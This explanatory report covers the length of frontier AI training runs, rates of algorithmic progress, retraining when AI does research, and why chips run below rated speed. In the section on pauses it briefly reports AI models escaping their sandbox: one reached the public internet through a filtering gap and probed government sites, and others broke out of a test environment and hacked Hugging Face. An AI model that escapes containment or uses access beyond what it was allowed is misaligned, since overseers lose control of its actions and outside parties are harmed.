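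Afterwards the team trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun used 150 petaFLOP/s-days, about a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute, and won more than 98 percent of its games against the finished OpenAI Five. Rerun was still improving when the team stopped training it.

The paper gives Rerun's length as two months, although its dates for the run, 18 May to 12 June 2019, are less than four weeks apart. Two months fits the other figures better. Over two months, Rerun would have averaged 2.5 petaFLOP/s, compared with OpenAI Five's 4.3 over 180 days. That ratio is within the range given by Berner and colleagues, who put OpenAI Five at one to three times Rerun's scale. Over 25 days, Rerun would have had a higher average than OpenAI Five.

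The comparison looks bad for long runs with many upgrades. Ten months of training produced a weaker model than Rerun did with 150 petaFLOP/s-days on the final design, so at least four-fifths of the longer run's compute had no lasting benefit. The older model also levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached, which suggests that more training would not have closed the gap.

The team could not have trained Rerun in June 2018, however, because it worked out Rerun's design during the long run. Restarting after each of the twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months by the team's rough estimate, though it would probably have made fewer changes in that case. With surgery, the researchers also always had a strong player on which to test new ideas. Continuing the old run was therefore useful for developing the system, even though it was a wasteful way to train the final version.

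Some of the waste was specific to the game, because OpenAI Five spent months learning from rules that no longer applied at the end, while most of what a language model learns from text stays useful. A newer experiment on language models went better. *KITE* (2026) expanded a 47-billion-parameter model to 67 billion parameters partway through training and compared it with a 63-billion-parameter model trained normally with about the same total compute. The expanded model's training loss, a measure of prediction error, was only slightly lower, at 1.5900 against 1.5921, but the expansion evidently did no harm. The experiment made a single planned change and used the same data throughout, which is much easier to get right than twenty unplanned changes.

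### New models on old bases

Developers also start training from the parameters of an earlier base model, the product of pre-training, instead of from random numbers.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has done this on a large scale. It trained the base model of *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens, with 32 billion of its trillion parameters active at a time. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it trained that base model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images together. At six operations per active parameter per token, the first run took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second about 2.9 × 10²⁴. The total for *Kimi K2.5* is therefore about twice that for *Kimi K2*, with each run supplying about half.

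Other companies build on open base models. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, a news page, the start-up Cognition made its SWE-2.1 coding model by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to a base model from Moonshot. A new model doesn't always take more compute to train than the last one. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training, the stages after pre-training, with a smaller model.

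The ceiling on a single run would still matter if a developer never started afresh and accumulated years of training in one model, because old compute loses much of its value. Suppose the developer's cluster gets 2.4x faster each year, the combined growth in chips and peak speed, while algorithms improve 3x a year. After many years, 52 percent of the operations that went into the model would be more than nine months old, but they would supply only 23 percent of its effective compute. Keeping the whole history instead of just the last nine months would double the raw total but add only about 30 percent to effective compute. This assumes upgrades as smooth as those behind the 17-month figure.

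Compute summed over generations therefore exceeds the limit, and a regulator who counts cumulative operations would count the full total, but the model itself gains much less. Meta's experience shows why a developer might prefer to discard an old base model. Meta rebuilt its pre-training methods over nine months. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) reports that the new methods match the company's earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Continuing from Maverick would therefore have saved, at best, less than a tenth of the compute used to train it.

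Moonshot also seems to have trained a new model from scratch after K2.5. Kimi K3 has a new architecture and 2.8 trillion parameters, and its model card reports a gain in scaling efficiency of about 2.5x over K2. Reusing an earlier model therefore seems to work best over several months, between larger design changes.

### How fast algorithms improve now

Newer measurements of algorithmic progress, the rate that matters most for the limit, fall into two groups. One group is near the 3x a year that Epoch AI used in 2025. K3 came out about a year after K2, so its 2.5x gain is roughly a yearly rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates and also gets 2.5x, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year. For open models, algorithms accounted for about 3x after subtracting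 the fall in hardware prices. At these rates, the best run length is about nine to ten months. But *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running models, and the pooled figure relies mainly on the same kind of evidence. Training efficiency may improve at a different rate.

The other group of estimates is much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the training compute of models that reach the same score on an index of capabilities. The weighted average across score levels is 60x a year, and the median is 16x. The best run would last 2.7 months at 60x and 3.9 months at 16x.

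These figures describe how quickly others can match a level that someone has already reached, which is often easier than reaching it first. A follower can train its model on the outputs of a better one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. A developer at the frontier has no better model to copy, so the fast rates are a reason for short runs mainly for followers.

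Company announcements mix the two kinds of progress. Meta measured its tenfold gain against its own model from about a year earlier, whereas Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the start-up's recipe with the leading open base models. It reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. Magic estimated such savings by measuring how well the models predicted text they hadn't seen and fitting a curve to its own results at different amounts of compute. The advantage over Kimi K2 was 16x on mathematics papers and 108x on computer science papers, so it depends heavily on what a developer wants its model to know.

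Magic's gain came from tens of changes over an unstated period, so it can't be used as a yearly rate. It does show how much training recipes can differ between developers at the same time. Statistical estimates often assume that they don't differ, and one critic calculated that dropping this assumption could lower the growth rate in an earlier Epoch AI paper by up to a factor of nine.

For a frontier developer, a rate of 2.5x to 3x still looks like the safest basis for a limit, though the evidence is weak and the rate may be rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The trend was roughly two to three times faster for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of this speedup comes from using more compute, both in reinforcement learning and when the models answer, so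 it doesn't show that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast.

AI systems are also doing more of the research. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by its own model rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to the article in 新智元. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, infers that AI coding tools have at least doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done, assuming the code is as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

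Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress, because experiments also need chips. If the rate did double, from 3x a year to 9x (3x every six months), the best run length would fall from 8.6 months to 4.8. A developer whose runs last three months could then usefully lengthen them by 1.6x instead of 2.9x. Faster research therefore improves models but reduces how much training compute longer runs can add.

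### Retraining when AI does the research

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examines an extreme version of this in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He supposes that AI has taken over all AI research and that each advance in algorithms speeds up the next. Each new generation still has to be trained, which took about three months in early 2025, and Davidson asks whether that wait would stop the acceleration.

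Davidson argues on theoretical grounds that retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress only a little. Ignoring retraining, he estimates that the efficiency of AI software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the pace doubles only if training also takes half as long. The developer can halve training time by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. This raises the requirement from five doublings to six, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. In an aggressive scenario where one doubling would have been enough, the requirement rises to two, which is a much bigger delay.

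His spreadsheet models show a larger effect. They begin when AI takes over the research, with algorithms already doubling in efficiency every month. They assume the developer puts half its compute into research and half into continual retraining. The table gives the time until efficiency becomes infinite in the models, though in reality progress would reach some other limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run 100 days | Retraining, first run 30 days |
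|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | — |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. The delay is larger than in the theoretical analysis because the spreadsheets start with long runs and very fast research. In that analysis, developers shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up.

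The waiting model suggests that developers would shorten their runs if research sped up. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the best run would last about 42 days. A 100-day run would be far too long, so the 30-day results seem closer to what a well-prepared developer would face. Research could still speed up suddenly while that developer was in the middle of a long run.

Davidson's theoretical result also depends on spreading training over enough chips. A run is a sequence of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. If a better algorithm needs less work per step but just as many steps, the run gets shorter only if the developer can still divide each step's work among as many chips as before. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could cause a much longer delay if the developer can't do this.

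In experiments during the OpenAI Five project, Berner and colleagues used eight times as many chips to process eight times as much data in each training step. Early in training, the system reached a given skill level only about 2.5 times faster. They suspected that the gain would be larger later in training. Language models may behave differently.

Some algorithms save a larger share of compute in bigger runs, which is a further problem with training an equally good model on half the compute. Epoch AI describes one comparison from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer that cuts a run's compute to save time could therefore lose part of the efficiency gain it expected.

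Spreading a run over more chips can also increase the total compute it needs. In the OpenAI Five experiment, using eight times as many chips made training 2.5 times faster, so reaching the same skill took 3.2 times the compute. If large language models behaved the same way, faster research could shorten runs and still raise each model's training compute, because developers would use many more chips to save time.

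## How long frontier runs last and how close they are to the limit

The largest training runs whose length is public took about three months. That is roughly a third of the waiting model's 8.6-month limit at 2025 rates of progress in chips and algorithms, and a little over 40 percent of its seven-month limit when budgets grow too. But developers have disclosed very little since early 2025, and a run's length depends partly on what one counts as part of it.

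### What counts as the length of a run

A current AI model goes through pre-training, then reinforcement learning and other kinds of post-training, sometimes with gaps in between. For the waiting model, run length should be measured from when the developer commits to its chips and algorithms until the AI model is ready, so all of these stages count. Published lengths seem to cover mainly pre-training. Epoch AI lists 89 days for Llama 3.1 405B, while Meta's figures imply 75 to 82 days for pre-training alone. That leaves only a week or two for anything else, and the difference could simply be error.

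A run's length should also include time when training is paused. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model training on search tasks, which should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filtering and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the halt from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days. The wider pause began around 25 September, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, so other runs lost about six days.

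The halt may not have touched pre-training at all, since a model that is only learning to predict text doesn't use tools. What OpenAI resumed on 1 October was reinforcement learning and internal use of its models, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. (The story puts the original incident on 2 September, probably a slip for the 20th.)

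Suppose a run needs 90 days of active training and is paused for 11, so its duration T rises to 101 days. The productive share of that time falls in proportion, which lowers overall utilization from 0.36 to 0.32. Training compute stays the same because the two changes cancel. The waiting model counts all 101 days, since rivals' chips and algorithms keep improving while the run is paused. The developer can give the chips other work during the pause.

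A pause before a run starts isn't counted in T, even though it delays the model as much as a pause in the middle would. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" were still on hold, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. Pausing before a run sets the developer back less than pausing in the middle, because the run can still use whatever algorithms researchers find in the meantime. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge, according to Condon. If it does so often, the gap between calendar time and active time will grow.

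Among well-documented runs, OpenAI Five has the largest gap so far between calendar time and time spent training, at 296 days against 180. The choice of figure matters when testing the waiting model.

### The trend and the crossing date

Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, estimated that training runs for large language models have lengthened by 1.4x a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. They fitted an exponential trend to the 38 models released after 2020 that had an estimate of training time and ranked among the five largest by compute at publication.

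At that rate, runs reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. Both the trend and the limit are uncertain, so Epoch AI repeatedly drew random values for each and calculated when they would meet. The middle 90 percent of the dates run from August 2025 to September 2029. The trend is based on model release dates, so a model released in May 2027 after an 8.6-month run must have started training by the end of August 2026. If the central estimate is right, such a run is already under way.

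The rate of 1.4x is lower than the 1.53x a year in Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth. That breakdown covered models of every kind, took the ten largest at a time instead of the five largest, and began in 2018. The earlier start probably explains much of the difference. Some of the large models of 2018 and 2019 trained for only a few days: BERT-Large for four, RoBERTa Large for five. Including such short early runs raises the measured growth rate, although OpenAI Five, from the same period, trained for 296 days, which lowers it. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since the range for the higher rate, 1.37x to 1.71x, overlaps the range for the lower one.

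Run length has grown more slowly in wider samples. Epoch AI finds growth of 1.2x a year since 2010 among all notable models, excluding those fine-tuned from earlier ones. Sevilla, commenting on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, put the growth at about 30 percent a year over the past decade. He extrapolated from recent large runs of about 90 days to nine-month runs by the end of the decade, about three years after May 2027.

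### A plateau at three months

A single growth rate doesn't show that the trend changed in the middle of the period. The next table lists some of the largest language models whose run lengths Epoch AI has recorded. The last column gives the run length implied by steady growth of 1.4x a year, calculated backwards from 8.6 months in May 2027.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Run length | Length on the trend |
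|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days | 25 days |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 32 days | 40 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days | 47 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days | 64 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days | 82 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days | 102 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days | 123 days |

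Run length rose sixfold in under three years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then didn't rise over the next two years. Two other large models of 2024, Mistral Large and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, had similar run lengths of 104 and 92 days.

Longer runs supplied 44 percent of the growth in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, measured on a log scale. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, compute rose about 17-fold while the run got slightly shorter, so all of the growth came from clusters that did more operations per second. For the largest models, duration may have stopped contributing to compute growth in 2023, when runs were still much shorter than any limit in the waiting model.

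The evidence for a plateau is thin because it rests on a handful of models and depends on the choice of endpoints. GPT-4 may also have taken unusually long. People connected with EleutherAI claimed in 2023 that OpenAI had lengthened the run by changing the hardware partway through. If so, the underlying run length in early 2023 was below 95 days, and some growth may have continued after that. But even then, Grok 3 would be well below the trend.

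Developers that trained for longer had much smaller clusters. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B for 180 days, and LG trained the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 for 133 days. Dividing Falcon-180B's training compute by its training time gives an average of about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a twentieth of the average for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The longer runs partly made up for having fewer chips. Six-month runs are evidently feasible, but in the cases they have disclosed, the developers with the most chips chose shorter ones, probably because they valued an early release more than the extra compute.

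When run length reaches the limit depends on whether it starts growing again, and from what level. Both columns of dates in the next table assume it grows 1.4x a year. The first follows the fitted trend, and the second starts from Grok 3's 90 days in February 2025.

| Limit | Case | Crossing on the trend | Crossing from Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 months | Chips, algorithms and budgets improve | September 2026 | August 2027 |
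| 8.6 months | Chips and algorithms improve | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 12 months | Sevilla's rough upper bound | May 2028 | April 2029 |
| 17 months | The developer upgrades algorithms during the run | May 2029 | April 2030 |

Apart from May 2027, these dates are simple extrapolations. Starting from the observed length instead of the fitted one delays the crossing by about 11 months, and using the one-year limit instead of the seven-month limit delays it by about 20 months. The growth rate matters more. From the fitted length of 123 days in February 2025, runs would reach 8.6 months in late 2026 if they lengthened by 1.53x a year, in spring 2029 at 1.2x a year, and never if the plateau continues.

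### What is known about 2026

The latest entry in Epoch AI's list of run lengths is EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of mid-2026 was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs may well have happened since Grok 4, but outsiders can't measure them if developers publish neither the compute nor the dates.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 162 days on 100,000 H100s, 81 days on 200,000 and about a month on 500,000, assuming Llama 3.1 405B's overall utilization of 0.36 and a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip. A developer can therefore shorten its runs if its supply of chips grows faster than the training compute its largest model needs. Given how often the leading companies now release models, some have probably done so.

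Reinforcement learning makes the answer less clear. OpenAI's reference to its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs suggests that these are now big projects with their own schedules. A model might spend two months in pre-training, wait, and then spend several more months in reinforcement learning. Its total time from first commitment to release could therefore still be growing even if pre-training has levelled off. The public data aren't enough to tell whether it is. They do give some reason to doubt that pre-training runs kept getting longer after 2023, and they show no sign of a run approaching seven months.

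The uncertainty matters for regulators as well as forecasters. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* points out that inspectors who visit data centres at intervals are more likely to miss a short run. Short runs also give researchers less time to examine a model while it trains.

### A test of the waiting model

That 2023 paper, which grew out of a mentoring programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, also contains the most direct attempt to check the waiting model against actual runs. The team kept 95 of 746 training runs, mostly because the other entries didn't record how long training took. They also emailed many AI researchers to ask how they chose the length of a run. Many didn't answer, and many who did said they couldn't reveal it.

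The researchers first checked whether any run exceeded the limits. They used the four scenarios from Sevilla and colleagues (2022) with a newer estimate of algorithmic progress. This gave limits of 42.6 months if only chips improve, 10.0 months if chips and algorithms improve, 9.1 months if chips improve and budgets grow, and 5.4 months if all three happen. The longest run in the data lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, so it exceeded only the 5.4-month limit.

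That run was almost certainly OpenAI Five. The paper dates it to 2019, and 4,320 hours is exactly 180 days, the length of OpenAI Five's active training. But the limits refer to calendar time, and OpenAI Five took 9.7 calendar months, so it exceeded the 9.1-month limit too and came within about a week of the 10-month one. It also lasted longer than the 8.6 months that Epoch AI calculated in 2025.

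OpenAI Five's run is weaker evidence against the limits than it seems. The two limits it exceeded both assume that a developer spends its whole budget on the first day. All of the shorter limits also assume that the developer keeps its original algorithms, but OpenAI's team changed its algorithms during the run. The 17-month limit, which assumes constant upgrades, fits this case better. The only other run longer than six months in Epoch AI's current list is DreamerV3, which lasted 272 days and used so little compute that a single chip could have done the work.

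The other checks tested whether developers weigh run length against better hardware. If they did, they should mostly use recent chips, but the average run used a GPU released 2.54 years earlier, which roughly halved the computing speed per dollar. The chips were no newer in larger runs, averaging three years old in those above 10²⁰ FLOP.

The model also implies that among runs finishing at about the same time, longer ones should use worse chips because they started earlier. The researchers found no such pattern within individual years, except in 2016, for which they had only four runs. This is only weak evidence against the model. If chips improve 1.35x a year, starting three months earlier means giving up only about 8 percent in price-performance, and new chips come out too rarely for most runs to lose even that. Developers also use chips of very different ages, so an effect this small would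 be hard to see in 95 runs even if every run followed the model.

A third pattern was that longer runs bought much more compute per dollar, with run length accounting for about 85 percent of the variation among the longer and larger runs. Some of this correlation is automatic, since the paper calculates compute per dollar by multiplying the speed a dollar buys by the run's length, and the lengths ranged from hours to months. Still, developers would have gained nothing from training for longer if they had already been at the best length, so the pattern means that most runs stopped far short of the point at which waiting for better chips would have been worthwhile.

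The finding about old chips is the strongest of these, because a developer that cared mainly about compute per dollar would not routinely give up half of it. The researchers were more than 95 percent confident that the waiting model did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths, and 85 percent confident that this would remain true.

The upper limit is better supported than the explanation. Short runs on old chips are consistent with a limit but are weak evidence for it, because any theory in which developers prefer short runs also predicts them. The support for the limit comes mainly from calculations based on how chips and algorithms improve. The data show only that developers have rarely come near it.

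The researchers offered a cruder limit of their own, about six months for runs before 2030. They based it partly on the longest run so far. The limit would have been almost ten months if they had counted OpenAI Five by calendar time. They also extrapolated from the longest run of each year and got 6.6 months in 2030. The typical run in their data showed no upward trend. They warned that the yearly maximum might be rising only because their data included many more runs from 2019 to 2022 than from earlier years.

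### How long chips stay in use

Old chips are common even for training frontier models. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip design's public release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it, again counting the ten largest models by compute as frontier. The median was 3.9 years for five designs starting with NVIDIA's V100, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5, and 2.6 years for the seven older designs in the sample. The newer designs were also used to train more frontier models, an average of 9.3 each, compared with 2.1 for the older ones.

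These working lives are approximate. Models usually come out weeks or months after training ends, which makes the figures slightly too high. But Epoch AI left out any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers may use it again, and this could lower the figures by excluding some of the designs that will last longest. Developers also hadn't always disclosed their chips, but Epoch AI could narrow down the possibilities enough that there was real doubt about only 9 of 88 frontier models.

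If price-performance improves 1.35x a year, a buyer can get about 3.2 times as much speed per dollar after 3.9 years. Even so, developers kept training some of their largest models on the older design. This makes sense because once a developer has paid for a chip, it is worth using as long as its work is worth more than its electricity and its space in the data centre.

The waiting model requires only that money spent later buys better chips, even if older ones remain useful. This holds for a developer about to order a new cluster. But a frontier chip design stays in use for more than five times as long as an 8.6-month run, and a developer that buys a cluster will usually train several models on it. For the second or third model, unless a delivery of new chips is due, the limit is 11 months, based on algorithmic progress alone, rather than 8.6 months.

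A chip design may be used for frontier training for longer than individual chips are, since a developer may have bought its A100s, for example, two years after they first went on sale. Some chips may therefore have done frontier training for only a year or two. Even so, they could have completed more than one run at the 8.6-month limit, or several of the three-month runs that developers have favoured.

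## Why chips in a training run work well below their rated speed

Utilization, like run length, has a ceiling, and training runs start far below it. For most of Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training, each step covered about 16 million tokens, which takes 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. At peak speed, 16,384 H100s would finish a step in 2.4 seconds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 41 percent model FLOP utilization (MFU) for this number of chips, which means a step took about 5.9 seconds. The extra 3.5 seconds had several unrelated causes, and the run lost more time to failures between steps.

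### What MFU counts

For N chips of peak speed P, the formula is

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (N × P)

Training takes about six FLOP per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter that a given token uses. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. For example, *Beam*, from the AI company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Counting all 501 billion would inflate its MFU 21-fold.

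The formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* adds 12 × L × H × Q × T operations per token for attention, where L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads per layer, Q the size of a head and T the length of the text in tokens. This adds little for most of Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training, but at 131,072 tokens, the length Meta used at the end, the formula gives attention more operations than everything else combined. Reflection leaves attention out of Beam's MFU because it added only about 2 percent in pre-training, where Beam's attention stays within each document.

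The choice of peak speed can greatly change a run's model FLOPs utilization (MFU). *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, divides the achieved speed by the chip's BF16 peak. An H100 is twice as fast in FP8, so a run that did all its arithmetic in FP8 at half the FP8 peak would score 100 percent. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) avoids this problem by calculating how long each operation would take at the peak for its own number format, then dividing the total by the actual step time. For TPU runs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* counts only the time when the chips are busy with the model's operations, so idle gaps don't lower the result. Two MFU figures are comparable only if both teams calculated them the same way.

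Hardware utilization, unlike MFU, includes recomputed operations. Redoing the whole forward pass, the first part of a training step, raises the number of operations per parameter per token from six to eight. A hardware utilization of 60 percent then corresponds to an MFU of 45 percent.

Neither measure accounts for time when training has stopped, but productive time does. Reflection calls this measure goodput, Meta calls it effective training time, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, calls it the effective training time ratio.

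### Arithmetic and memory

In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text. The backward pass calculates how each parameter should change. The chips then combine their results, and a program called the optimizer updates the parameters. Most of the operations in both passes are multiplications of large matrices, and a chip's peak speed refers to this kind of work.

A chip can fall short of its rated speed even on a single large matrix multiplication. Schultheis and Alistarh multiplied two matrices of 16,384 rows and columns on NVIDIA's L40S, a professional graphics card, and reached 270 trillion FLOP/s, three-quarters of the advertised 362 trillion. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, reached about 70 percent of its advertised speed. The chips probably had to lower their clock speeds because they drew too much power or got too hot.

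Two gaming cards exceeded their stated peaks. The RTX 4090 reached 103 percent and the RTX 5060 Ti up to 108 percent, presumably because they ran at a higher clock speed than the one used to calculate the official figure. A stated peak is not an exact physical limit. Developers don't use any of these chips for frontier runs, so three-quarters is only a rough guide to what an H100 can sustain. Heat also affects large clusters. During Llama's training, speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the chips ran slower in the midday heat.

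Many other operations do very little arithmetic on each number they fetch, and for these the chip's memory sets the pace. A formula known as the roofline gives the highest speed an operation can reach. *MoFa* (2025), a mathematical model for predicting training speed, uses it in this form:

attainable speed = the smaller of I × B and P

Here I is the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory, B is the memory's bandwidth in bytes per second, and P is the chip's peak speed in operations per second. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second and move 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so a computation must do about 300 operations per byte to keep the chip fully busy.

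Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes 2n³ operations. In a 16-bit format, it moves at least 6n² bytes, so the chip does at most n/3 operations per byte. An H100 can in principle run at full speed when the matrices are larger than about 900 by 900. Adding two long lists of numbers takes only one operation for every six bytes moved, which limits the H100 to at most 0.55 trillion additions a second, less than a thousandth of its peak. Such operations contribute almost nothing to a training step's FLOP but can take up a noticeable part of its time.

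Programmers reduce this loss by fusing operations, so that the chip performs several on the same data before writing the result back to memory. Reflection fused many steps in Beam, including parts of attention and of the routing between experts. Fusion can't remove the loss entirely, because the data still has to reach the chip at least once.

Faster arithmetic lowers utilization further if memory speed doesn't rise with it. When Schultheis and Alistarh switched a 7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090 from BF16 to FP8, training became only 59 percent faster, though the chip's peak speed for the main calculations doubled. MFU fell from 71 to 61 percent. Converting numbers between formats took extra time, and the memory-limited operations gained little.

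Chips can run a large model quite close to their peak speed under good conditions. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) reports 76 percent MFU for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on 64 TPUs as it read large batches of text. Unlike training, this requires only a forward pass, so the chips don't have to exchange gradients or store intermediate results for a backward pass.

### Recomputation and communication

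Developers who have enough memory can avoid recomputation. Meta trained Llama on texts of 8,192 tokens without it, after analysing memory use in detail and freeing data as soon as possible. Reflection also avoided it in pre-training but recomputed everything in reinforcement learning on long texts. *MoFa* describes two options that can take less time than full recomputation: selective recomputation, which repeats only attention, and offloading, which moves the intermediate results to the main computer's memory while the chip works on the next layer. Offloading also slows training if the transfer takes longer than the calculation.

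Communication is harder to avoid because a frontier model doesn't fit on one chip. At two bytes each, Llama's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, about ten times an H100's memory, and the optimizer needs several times more. Developers therefore split the work in several ways at once, each of which requires chips to exchange results. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrices among chips, pipeline parallelism divides the layers, and data parallelism gives different text to separate copies of the model.

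Some connections between chips are much faster than others. In Beam's cluster, each chip could send about 900 gigabytes a second to others in its rack but only 50 to chips in another rack. Developers keep the exchanges that need the most bandwidth within a server or rack and use the slower network for exchanges that can take longer.

They also try to hide communication by running it at the same time as calculation. To do this for a matrix multiplication, they cut the work into s pieces and send the results of one piece while the chip calculates the next. If the calculation alone takes time A and the communication alone takes time B, *MoFa* estimates the total as

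(1/s) × the smaller of A and B + the larger of αA and βB

The first term is the time taken by the piece that has nothing to run alongside it. The factors α and β are usually above 1 because calculation and communication compete for the same hardware. Suppose a calculation takes 10 milliseconds and its communication takes 4, for a total of 14 if they run one after the other. Splitting the work into four pieces and overlapping them reduces the total to 11 milliseconds if they don't compete, or 11.5 if overlapping slows the calculation by 5 percent.

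For Llama 3.1 405B on 64 chips, *MoFa* predicts that this kind of overlap cuts the time that tensor parallelism adds to each training step from 2.1 seconds to 0.5, and shortens the whole step from 25.9 seconds to 24.3. Its predictions of training speed were within 3 percent of measurements on three models.

Computation can crowd out communication on a chip. During Beam's development, a small routine that rescales numbers between layers took up so much of each chip that communication couldn't run at the same time. Reflection replaced the routine with an equivalent one, which made the whole step 10 percent faster.

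Some losses come from managing the run rather than from the model itself. Reflection found that gathering statistics about the run from about 6,000 chips took 15 seconds each time. At first the team collected them only every 100 steps, then combined small messages into larger ones, which cut the time to about a second. Python, the programming language used to control the training, also pauses now and then to clear unused memory. When one chip pauses, the others have to wait, so Reflection made them all pause together every 50 steps.

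### Idle pipeline stages

Pipeline parallelism causes a loss of its own even when every chip and connection is perfect. The developer divides the layers into p stages on different chips and the batch into m smaller pieces called micro-batches. The last stage can't start until the first micro-batch has passed through all the others, and at the end of the step the early stages run out of work in the same way. If each micro-batch spends the same time in every stage, a stage works for m units of time in a step that lasts m + p − 1. The idle share is

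(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 16 stages and 64 micro-batches, this is 15/79, or 19 percent.

Using more micro-batches reduces the idle share, but the developer can't add them freely. Beyond a certain batch size, extra text in each step does little for learning. Because this limits the batch, adding copies of the model leaves each copy with fewer micro-batches. If the developer doubles the number of copies and keeps the batch the same, each copy has 32 micro-batches and the idle share rises to 32 percent. Llama's MFU fell from 43 to 41 percent when Meta went from 8,000 to 16,000 chips, which Meta attributes to the smaller batch for each copy.

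Interleaving also reduces idle time. Each chip handles V smaller groups of layers from different parts of the model instead of one large group, so the later chips can start sooner. Meta gives the resulting ratio of idle time to working time as (p − 1) ÷ (V × m). With 16 stages (p), 64 micro-batches (m) and V equal to 4, idle time is 5.9 percent of working time, or 5.5 percent of the whole step.

But every micro-batch now has to move between chips V times as often. In one case that *MoFa* examines, raising V from 8 to 16 for Llama 3.1 405B saved one second of idle time but added 2.7 seconds of communication. Because reducing one loss can make another worse, finding the best settings takes a lot of trial and error.

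The stages also need to take the same amount of time. Meta removed one layer each from the first and last stages because the chips running those stages have extra work at the model's input and output.

### Failures and slow machines

Hardware failures are the most visible source of lost time between steps. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of Llama's pre-training in 2024. Of these, 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Meta traced about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, mostly in the GPUs and their memory.

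Individual chips were quite reliable, since 419 failures among 16,384 chips amount to one per chip every 5.8 years. But training is normally synchronous, so every chip must finish its part of a step before the next step begins, and a single failure can stop them all. Even so, the run was productive more than 90 percent of the time, which means the average interruption lost at most 17 minutes.

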